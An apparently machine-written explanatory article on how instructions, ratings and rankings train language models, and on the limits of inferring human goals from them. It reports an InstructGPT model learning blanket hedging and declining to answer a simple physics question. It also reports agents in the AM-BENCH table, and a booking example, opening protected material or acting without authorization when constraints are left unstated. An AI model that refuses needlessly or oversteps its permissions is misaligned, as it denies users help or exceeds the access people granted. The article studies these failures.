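# What instructions, ratings and rankings can and cannot tell an AI about human goals

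## How AI models learn goals from instructions, ratings and rankings

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people want. A system's alignment goal is what the people concerned want it to do, respect and avoid, whether or not they have said so. Nobody has written such a goal down in full, so developers gather evidence about it from people and train models on that evidence. The evidence comes in a few fixed formats, or channels. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the standard channels are ratings, rankings, and instructions with example answers. A rating scores a single answer, such as with a thumbs up or a mark on a seven-point scale. A ranking orders two or more answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of two answers is called a comparison.

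Language models need this training because pretraining teaches them a different task from helping the person who typed a question. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had only pretrained. Given a short program and a question about the purpose of one of its lists, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as an exam page might, instead of an answer.

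### One record of each kind

An instruction record pairs a task with a finished answer. In *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) describe the usual form as an instruction, an input and an output. For example, the instruction might be "Summarize this email in one sentence", with the email as the input and the one-sentence summary as the output. When a person writes the output, it demonstrates the behavior that person thinks is right. Often a model writes the output instead. Alpaca, a public collection from 2023, consists of 52,000 instructions that a language model generated.

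A rating record contains a prompt, one answer and a number. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer made up facts, gave harmful advice or kept to a limit in the instruction, like "two paragraphs or less". The researchers used these ratings to evaluate finished models. Other projects, such as the crowdsourced conversation dataset OpenAssistant, collect ratings for training.

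A comparison record contains a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator has marked as better. An annotator is a person, or a model standing in for one, who gives ratings or rankings. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes this format and recommends it for preferences that are "hard to define by using specific labels". A ranking of more than two answers can be split into comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers at a time. An ordering of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Those 36 all come from one person looking at one prompt, so they are not independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate, the model they were training overfitted in a single pass through the data.

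### From records to a trained model

Developers use instruction records for supervised fine-tuning. For each record, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the example answer more probable after that prompt. Pretraining uses the same computation on different text. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts. After one pass through the data, the model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, yet further passes produced answers that people liked better. Imitating the demonstrations closely was evidently a different target from producing answers that people like.

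Ratings and rankings enter by another route. A person can judge only so many answers, so developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, to stand in for the judge. With ratings the fit is direct: the reward model learns to predict the score. Comparisons contain no score, and developers need an assumption that links hidden rewards to visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the odds of choosing one answer over another depend only on the difference between their rewards. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

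P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With equal rewards, the probability is 50 percent. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73 percent. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the answer with the higher reward and 1.31 if they picked the other one. The algorithm adjusts the rewards to make the average loss over all comparisons as low as it can.

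The formula uses only differences between rewards, so rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average reward of zero. The absolute level of reward is a first, harmless example of something not identifiable from comparisons, meaning that no number of comparisons could determine it.

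In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts for this stage, without human labels. The whole procedure of collecting human judgments, learning a reward from them and training a model to score well on it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

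A reward model is only an estimate, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those the annotators judged. Developers therefore penalize the language model for moving far from where it started. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximize is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The balance between reward and penalty has an exact solution: the starting odds between two answers get multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.23 makes the better-scoring answer ten times likelier, relative to the other, than it was at the start. With no penalty, the model would learn to give the top-scoring answer every time, including where the top score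 is a mistake of the reward model.

### Why these formats won

Demonstrations take a lot of work, and for some tasks few people can write a good one. Summarizing a book takes days, but choosing the better of two summaries is much quicker. Yao and colleagues give this as the main reason developers moved from demonstrations toward feedback. Ratings and comparisons are also easy to combine. Developers can use thousands of judgments from people who never meet in one loss function and get a single number for each answer, which is the form that reinforcement learning requires.

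The evidence that made this method standard dates from 2022 and concerns models that are now obsolete. Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT models with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

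Most of these figures count contractors' judgments, so they mainly show that the method can fit a model to the preferences of the people judging it. The fit extended to contractors who had supplied no training data, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data 69.6 percent of the time, against 72.4 percent for contractors in it. Any two training contractors agreed only about 73 percent of the time, which leaves little room for a better score.

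Training the model to match its raters' judgments also had side effects. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from their own guidelines, which told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. The reward model had apparently learned to favor hedging in general.

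### The same channels in 2026

Leading laboratories still use these channels, though their documents give few details. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions outside workers who help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction tuning data and human-preference data among the material used after pretraining. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names neither ratings nor rankings, but its listed sources include users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, work that experienced professionals created for training, and synthetic data, which may include examples of instruction following. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model attributes part of its improved alignment to "grading during reinforcement learning", though the graders could be people,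 models or programs.

The annotator can also be a model. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, an early post on the company's methods, describes a training phase in which a model guided by written principles chooses the more harmless answer. The resulting data are still comparisons, but the preferences reflect the model's interpretation of those principles. In the much longer document now titled *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that the document plays a "crucial role" in training, and that by helpfulness they do not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user".

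### What the records might be evidence of

If following instructions and pleasing users are the wrong targets, it matters what a demonstration, a rating or a comparison is evidence of. Yet researchers often use "instructions", "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably, as Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) noted in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a review of more than 400 papers. Gabriel (2020) had already distinguished these terms in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*.

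A woman in Berlin types, "Book me the cheapest flight to Vienna on Friday." An AI assistant could align with any of five goals, each of which leads to a different booking. If it follows her instruction literally, it buys a ticket with two changes that lands on Saturday evening. Her intention is to reach her sister's wedding at noon on Saturday without spending much, and the cheapest flight that gets her there in time leaves at five on Friday morning. Her revealed preference, as economists call it, is what her behavior shows, and on every earlier trip she has picked the last flight of the evening. Her interest is what is objectively best for her. The midday flight costs thirty euros more but would be better for her health, because short nights give her migraines. Her values concern what she morally ought to do, and she believes that nobody should fly where a train runs.

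Gabriel finds a fault in each of them. Following instructions literally can give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and a fast system will meet situations for which nobody has formed an intention. Revealed preferences include some that hurt the person who has them and some for controlling or harming others. They also adapt to hardship, so people who have never had much may learn to want little. Gabriel also considers the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, but no one can observe these directly, and a well-informed person may still want to do harm. A person's interests don't determine what they are entitled to, since stealing may be in their interest. Gabriel therefore favors aligning AI with values, but grants that this leaves open which values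 to use and who should choose them.

Others share Gabriel's view of revealed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that they are not enough for robust alignment, since a click on a link need not benefit the person who clicks or reflect what that person values. Gabriel's positive proposal is more contested. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It suggests a narrower definition that researchers can at least ask people about: the criteria people use when making choices, excluding those that are merely means to something else.

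Yao and colleagues arrange the possible goals in three levels, from human instructions through human preferences to human values. These levels don't correspond neatly to types of training data. For example, Yao and colleagues class InstructGPT's demonstrations of how to follow instructions as evidence of preferences. Rankings can also reflect different priorities. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer the intention of whoever had written the prompt. The contractors were to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because these were what the researchers "really care about". The comparisons had the same format in both cases, so a mark beside answer A could mean that it was more helpful or that it was more truthful and harmless.

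Most of the prompts came from customers whom the contractors never met. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a user intended could differ from what a contractor thought the user intended. A contractor comparing two bookings for Vienna has only the typed sentence and doesn't know about the wedding, the migraines or the woman's views on trains.

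## When a signal is enough to identify a goal

Data can identify a person's goal only if different goals would produce different data, a property that statisticians call identifiability. If travelers on their way to a wedding typed the same words as travelers who only wanted a low fare, the contractor could not tell from the requests which goal a traveler had, even after reading a million of them.

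Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) define this idea precisely in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They write a goal as a reward function R, which gives a number to everything that can happen, and a channel as a function f that turns a goal into the data it would produce. f(R) stands for unlimited data. For comparisons, it is the exact probability that an annotator with goal R picks each answer in each pair. The goal is identifiable if no other goal R′ gives f(R′) = f(R). Otherwise it is partially identifiable, which means that the data can only narrow the possibilities to a group of goals. A better method of analysis doesn't help because, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, the failure comes from the setup and not from any one estimator.

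Noise, bias and a shortage of data can also lead a learner to the wrong goal. An annotator who errs at random on one comparison in ten is noisy. More data won't make that annotator's next answer more accurate, but random errors average out over a large sample, so noise mainly increases the amount of data a learner needs. Bias pushes answers in one direction. If annotators mistake length for quality, even a million comparisons will reflect that mistake. More data fixes only a shortage, which is not the problem when a goal is not identifiable.

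### The same data, two right answers

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove that when two goals produce identical data but call for different actions, any method errs at least half the time under at least one of them. Their subject is assistants that draw on a person's diaries and messages, but the proof covers any data. For the woman flying to Vienna, one goal calls for the cheapest ticket and the other for the five o'clock flight that gets her to the wedding. Because the data are the same under both goals, the probability of each booking is also the same, even if the method uses some randomness. If it buys the cheapest ticket with probability q, it buys the five o'clock flight with probability at most 1 − q. These two numbers can't both exceed 1/2, which gives the bound. For example, a method that buys the cheapest ticket 70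 percent of the time errs at least 70 percent of the time when the goal is to reach the wedding. Choosing between the two tickets by tossing a coin lowers the worst-case error rate to 50 percent, the minimum possible.

The bound applies to whichever goal the method serves worse. If nine in ten travelers are bargain hunters and the rest are wedding guests, a method that always buys the cheapest ticket is wrong for only 10 percent of travelers, but that includes every wedding guest. The nine-in-ten figure must also come from a source other than the requests, such as a model's prior knowledge of people.

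Alpay and Alpay mention three ways to identify which of the two goals is right: a reliable statement of the preference, an intervention that makes the two goals produce different data, or a justified reason to rule one of them out. They also define an ideal rule that returns an action only if it is the single best one under every goal not yet ruled out, and otherwise returns "unresolved". They distinguish returning "unresolved" from deciding to postpone. Waiting is itself an action, and the five o'clock flight may sell out while the assistant waits.

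### How much one answer can carry

Even when a goal is identifiable, each answer can rule out only a limited share of the alternatives. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it can sort goals into at most two groups, which gives at most 1 bit of information. In general, the maximum number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. A seven-point rating can carry up to log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking of four can carry up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

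Alpay and Alpay prove the matching lower limit for summaries of a person's history: m bits can separate at most 2^m cases. A learner therefore needs at least ten comparisons, four seven-point ratings or three rankings of four items to pick one goal out of a thousand. Thirty independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether an assistant may open a certain folder or spend more than a hundred euros, produce about a billion possible goals, which take at least thirty comparisons to tell apart. Text can carry much more information. Ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could in principle carry 156 bits, although real sentences carry far less because their words are partly predictable.

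A comparison between two answers carries a full bit about the annotator's goal only if both outcomes are equally likely beforehand and the goal alone determines the choice. If nine in ten annotators would pick the same answer whatever else they wanted, the comparison carries at most 0.47 bits. Noise also reduces the information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks the better answer 73 percent of the time when the reward gap is 1, and that choice carries only about 0.16 bits about which answer is better. A rating on a seven-point scale carries at most 1 bit if raters use only 5 and 6. A ranking of four answers carries less than 6 bits even though it contains six comparisons, because putting A over B and B over C already implies A over C. Annotators also miss some differences between answers, and those differences can't affect their choices.

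The choice of question matters as much. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a robot that must learn whether to avoid a rug, whether to keep it clean and whether to reach a target square. A person compares a path across the rug with a path around it. Both paths end at the target, so the answer gives information about the rug but not about the target. Large datasets can have the same problem. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned rewards are meaningful only between items that similar comparisons connect. If annotators compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data don't determine how the reward for a good poem compares with the reward for a good program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise treats the reward learned in RLHF as only partially identified and limited to the comparisons collected.

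### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Not every such gap needs filling. Skalse and colleagues judge an ambiguity by what the learned reward is for. Let g(R) be whatever a developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best behavior. The channel is good enough for that purpose if any two goals with the same data also give the same result:

f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R)

Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward, but the constant passes this test when the aim is to pick the best answer. In practice, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers either fix the constant by convention or use the reward only to compare answers. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can even differ between prompts. But if a developer sends every answer with a reward below zero to a human for review, the constants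 affect which answers people check, and comparisons can't reveal what those constants are.

Behavior also can't reveal some details of a reward function. Suppose a traveler's reward function adds 5 points for boarding a plane and deducts 5 for leaving it. Every completed trip has the same total as it would without these changes, so she behaves the same way. No record of her trips could reveal the changes, and they don't matter for planning her next trip.

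Other ambiguities are harmless until circumstances change. Suppose a flight lands on time half the time, and is worth 5 points on average to a traveler. She may value an on-time arrival at 10 and a late one at 0, or the reverse. Someone who sees only her bookings can't tell which, but doesn't need to know to book the same flight for her again. If the airline then fixes its delays, the flight is worth 10 to her if she prefers arriving on time and 0 if she prefers arriving late. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the probabilities of outcomes differ between where a system learns and where it is used, the data may put no limit on the learned value of an action. The result applies only when rewards depend on how things turn out, as the traveler's do.

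They find that most of the channels they studied are enough to compute the best behavior when the environment stays fixed. The exception is comparisons by someone who never errs, because these show how the person ranks outcomes but not how strongly they prefer one to another.

Data from a second environment can resolve the ambiguity. If the traveler also assigns 8 points to a flight with an 80 percent chance of arriving on time, only one solution remains, with 10 points for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) credit this method to earlier work by Cao and colleagues.

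### Inferring both the goal and the way a person pursues it

All of this assumes that the learner knows how goals produce data. The Bradley–Terry model is one assumption about that process. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens when the learner has no such assumption. Their learner knows the environment and can already predict what the person would do in any situation, so further observation would add nothing.

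They assume that behavior comes from a reward function R and a planner p, both hidden. The planner is their term for whatever turns the reward into action, including skill, habit, bias and error. Together, R and p produce the person's policy, π = p(R), which is what that person does in each situation. The learner sees π and has to recover R.

Many pairs of planner and reward fit the same policy. For any reward, some planner fits, because a planner may ignore the reward and produce π regardless. The woman who always books the last flight of the evening may want nothing and act from habit. She may be perfectly rational, with the sole goal at each moment of doing exactly what she does. Or she may detest all her choices and always pick the worst one. Each account predicts all her bookings. So does the true account with its signs reversed, in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants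 and systematically acts against it. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a learner in this position does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward it cannot rule out.

Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that scientists use to choose between theories with the same predictions, does little to identify the true goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. For any pair that fits, applying p to R gives π, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The absurd pairs are barely longer than that program, which puts them among the simplest explanations. A planner that follows π whatever the reward adds a line to it, and so does a reward that gives one point for following π. Reversing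 the signs of the true pair adds only about two minus signs, so simplicity hardly separates a goal from its opposite.

The last step, which they label a conjecture, is that the true pair is much longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. What people count as irrational also differs between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the policy alone doesn't determine it. The argument is only slightly weaker without this step, since the reversed pair would still be about as simple as the true one. The argument does depend on the programming language. In a contrived language the true pair could have a one-character name, and the proofs assume a language that can express operations such as "reverse the sign" briefly.

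Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. The two goals are exact opposites, yet either would explain her call. In practice an observer would watch her play other hands, but would already be assuming a good deal about how people act on their goals. Asking her doesn't avoid the difficulty, because her reply is also part of her policy. Taking "I want the money" as sincere is an assumption about her planner, the process that turns her goals into actions. Any rating or ranking she gives requires the same kind of assumption.

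People judge one another's goals all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals and conduct are reasonable, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and see finding a minimal set of them as the way to make progress.

### What modest assumptions buy

Even a weak assumption about a person's rationality rules out the most absurd accounts of their goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. It assumes only that the viewer's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks toward zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by treating the viewer's latest choice as the best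 one.

Even with that assumption, we can't tell how much the viewer likes anything. Someone who watches only thrillers may value thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0, or may value both at 1/2 and never bother to switch. Neither viewer could do better by choosing differently, so no method can tell from their choices which is which. The difference matters when no thriller is available or a thriller costs more.

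A stronger assumption recovers the values. Suppose the viewer settles into choosing each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the better option wins. Then

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) log(P(A)/P(B))

If the viewer picks thrillers three times as often as comedies and β is 1, the gap is log 3, or about 1.1. If β is 2, the same choices imply a gap of 0.55, so the observer must know β from another source. How easily rewards can be identified also depends on how people are assumed to judge behavior. One model assumes they add up the rewards in the part they see. Another assumes they judge behavior by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) reports earlier work by Knox and colleagues in which rewards were easier to identify under the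 regret model.

A learner could try to estimate people's biases from data instead of assuming a planner. Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using demonstrations across similar tasks. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that Shah and colleagues concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

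Combining channels helps when one of them distinguishes goals that the other can't. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, the reward model assigns each answer both an average reward and a spread around it. Comparisons can't identify both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper proposes adding two judgments of each answer against fixed standards. If 84 percent of judgments place an answer above a standard at 0 and 50 percent place it above a standard at 1, its average must be 1. On a normal curve, 84 percent lies above the point one spread below the average, so the spread must be 1 too. In simulations, the combined data recovered both quantities and comparisons alone did not. The calculation still assumes a normal curve and honest judgments. The learner also still needs a planner, because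 each new signal is more behavior to interpret.

### Every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues propose one planner for all channels. They treat any signal as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less rationally. Their framework, reward-rational choice, needs two things for each channel: the options the person had, and a rule ψ that translates each option into behavior of the AI system. The probability that a person with reward r picks option c is then

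P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. With two answers and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The other channels differ only in their options and translations.

| Signal | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two answers on offer | The answer itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The behavior itself |
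| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any behavior that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Reward or punishment | Plus or minus | Plus: what the system did. Minus: what the person expected |
| Off switch | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping at that point, or carrying on |

The options a person passed over can change how we interpret a signal. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, a person may punish good work because they had expected more.

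The framework also makes signals easy to combine. Suppose a learner gives equal odds to two goals for a traveler, saving money and arriving early, and each goal makes the flight that serves it worth 2 points more than the other. If she books the early flight, the odds that her goal is to arrive early are multiplied by exp(2), or 7.4, which makes that goal 88 percent likely. A second, independent signal of the same strength raises the probability to 98 percent. A system can also decide what to ask for next by calculating which signal would be most informative on average. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later for fine-tuning.

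Reward-rational choice escapes Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assumption. It specifies how people pursue their goals, and it can be wrong about that.

### When the assumed person is the wrong one

If the cheap flights had sold out before the traveler looked, her bookings would be no evidence about her goals, and the learner should have stayed at 50 percent. It reached 98 percent because it assumed she had options that she didn't, and more bookings would only make it more confident. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines errors of this type. In one example, a shopper can't judge a cheaper package on its merits, and a robot that doesn't realize this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback is the worst of the options the robot assumes were available, judged by the true reward, so the robot updates strongly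 toward the opposite goal. Some wrong assumptions do much less harm, so designers may be able to err on the safer side. Comparisons have an advantage because the options are on the screen. For a demonstration or an instruction, the learner has to guess what else the person considered.

A mistake about how people choose can be just as harmful. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once with the standard assumption of noisy rationality. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one grid, a short-sighted person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom, unaware of another at the top. A learner that assumes the person is nearly rational will infer that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one,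 while a learner that models the short-sightedness will not.

Every model of people is somewhat wrong, and Hong and colleagues prove that even a small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset of continuous actions, they can construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the dataset. They also prove a limit on the error for people whose choices respond smoothly to their rewards, which roughly means that making chocolate more rewarding never turns a chocolate lover toward vanilla. For such people, the expected squared error in the reward is at most (2/c) × D, where D measures how far the assumed behavior is from the real behavior and c measures how sharply choices depend on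 the reward. Halving D therefore halves the bound.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, small errors in the model of the person did not produce large errors in the inferred reward. This held in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with both simulated biases and a bias derived from real players. But these tasks are simple and have few possible goals. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model of the person would single out one reward. Their bound therefore limits the harm from a model that is already nearly right, but does not show how to find such a model from behavior alone.

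## Instructions: what people leave unsaid

People can put anything in an instruction, but they rarely include everything that matters. The woman flying to Vienna typed nine words, and an assistant has to infer the rest of her goal from other information.

### Ambiguity and missingness

An instruction is ambiguous if its words allow several readings. "On Friday" might mean leaving on Friday or arriving on Friday, which matters for a flight that lands after midnight. A requirement is missing if the instruction doesn't state it, as with the woman's need to be at the wedding by noon. Both are forms of underspecification because the request fits several goals that call for different behavior.

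In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to three parts of a task given to an agent, a language model that uses tools such as file browsers and command lines over many steps. The goal is the result the user wants. The context is the information needed to produce it, such as which files to use. The constraints are limits on how the agent may work, such as which data it may open and which changes need approval.

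One of their tasks varies the goal. The complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number, and the ambiguous one is for "a suitable summary" of the file. The third version names the file and lists what the agent must not open, but gives no task. Another task, a sales report, varies the context. The complete request names the authoritative source, the ambiguous one tells the agent to work this out from the sources available, and the third omits both this guidance and the instructions for submitting the report. A third task, finding three meeting times and drafting an invitation, varies the constraints. The complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles or a "validation packet" that contains credentials. The ambiguous one forbids only material that is clearly secret, while the packet's description makes it look like part of the submission process. The last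 version has no such prohibition.

Some unstated constraints follow from the verb the user chooses. If a user asks an agent to compare three hotels and it books one, *HINTBench* (2026) counts the booking as unauthorized, even if it goes smoothly. If the user asks for a booking and the agent makes it without confirming the price or the cancellation policy, the booking is authorized, and the mistake is the missing confirmation.

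Researchers also use the word "constraint" for a parameter that a task needs. Most constraints in *LHAW* by Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) are of this kind, such as the budget for "a reasonable flight" or the measure that defines a "top" customer. Agents handle missing parameters much better than missing prohibitions.

### Why people leave things out

When people give instructions, they leave out what they expect the listener to know. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example "Delete old documents to free up space." Most people who say this don't want to lose files they are still working on or have never backed up, but they would not think to tell a colleague so. Someone who asks an assistant to forward an email thread to a new vendor likewise expects the assistant to remove internal remarks about pricing.

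People also fail to foresee what will matter. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) describes a programmer who asks for the unique elements of a list without saying whether to keep them in order. The programmer may not realize that order matters until the elements come back scrambled. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports many such discoveries in two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. The study identified 203 cases in which a researcher rewrote a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that the first had lacked. Of these 176 first questions, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope such as a period or a population, 37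 percent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer. The study covered only rewritten questions, so the figures don't show how often a first question is good enough.

Third, people may leave things unsaid because they are wrong about what the system will do. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from the checking account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees. The customer may have thought the request was complete because the plan they expected would have satisfied it.

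These causes matter because they determine what an assistant can infer from silence. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a user would object to its opening the payroll folder, and the user's request doesn't mention the folder. If users who object say so nine times out of ten, silence lowers the probability of an objection to 9 percent. If they think the objection is too obvious to state and mention it only one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47 percent. The right inference depends on an assumption about how people turn goals into words, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner cannot get this kind of assumption from behavior alone.

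In training data, the finished answer that comes with an instruction fills some of these gaps, and Richter and colleagues use it this way. If a reference program keeps a list in order, for example, a model can learn that requests of this type should mention order. But an example answer shows only what its author did. If the author never opened the payroll folder, a model can't tell from the record whether the folder was off limits or just irrelevant.

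### The comparison with incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, for much the same reasons that instructions are. The parties can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee takes time, and some terms would be pointless because no court could check whether they were met. Some alignment researchers therefore treat the objectives people give to AI systems as incomplete contracts too. On this view, gaps are normal in any objective, and more careful drafting won't remove them all.

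Incomplete contracts work because institutions outside the contract supply the missing terms. A contract to renovate a kitchen needn't forbid the builder to dump rubble in the neighbor's garden, because law and custom already do. If the parties disagree about something less obvious, a judge can decide which term the contract implied. Both sides can therefore predict what the unstated terms are.

The comparison is limited because AI models differ from builders. Builders grew up among the norms that fill the gaps, and they have their own reasons to respect them, including lawsuits, reputation and conscience. Pretraining exposes a model to a lot of text about these norms, but nobody can sue the model, and whether it follows the norms depends on later training. That training relies largely on instructions, ratings and rankings, which have gaps of their own. Courts also work slowly and after the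 event. They can make a builder pay for repairs, but an agent can delete a thousand files before anyone notices. Some of the implied terms don't exist yet, because people have had only a few years to work out what an AI agent may read in a client's mailbox, whereas the customs about what a builder may do in a client's house developed over centuries.

### What agents do when something is missing

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of each type of gap by removing information from tasks that agents could otherwise do. They adapted 48 computer tasks from two existing benchmarks, including setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Each agent paired one of five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3)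 with one of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. Every agent attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each of the seven types of version.

A run counts as completed if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. It counts as compliant if the agent broke none of the constraints in the complete version of the task. Success requires both. The agents also had tools they didn't need, some of which opened protected material.

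| Gap in the task | Completed (%) | Compliant (%) | Successful (%) | Agent asked a question (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
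| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

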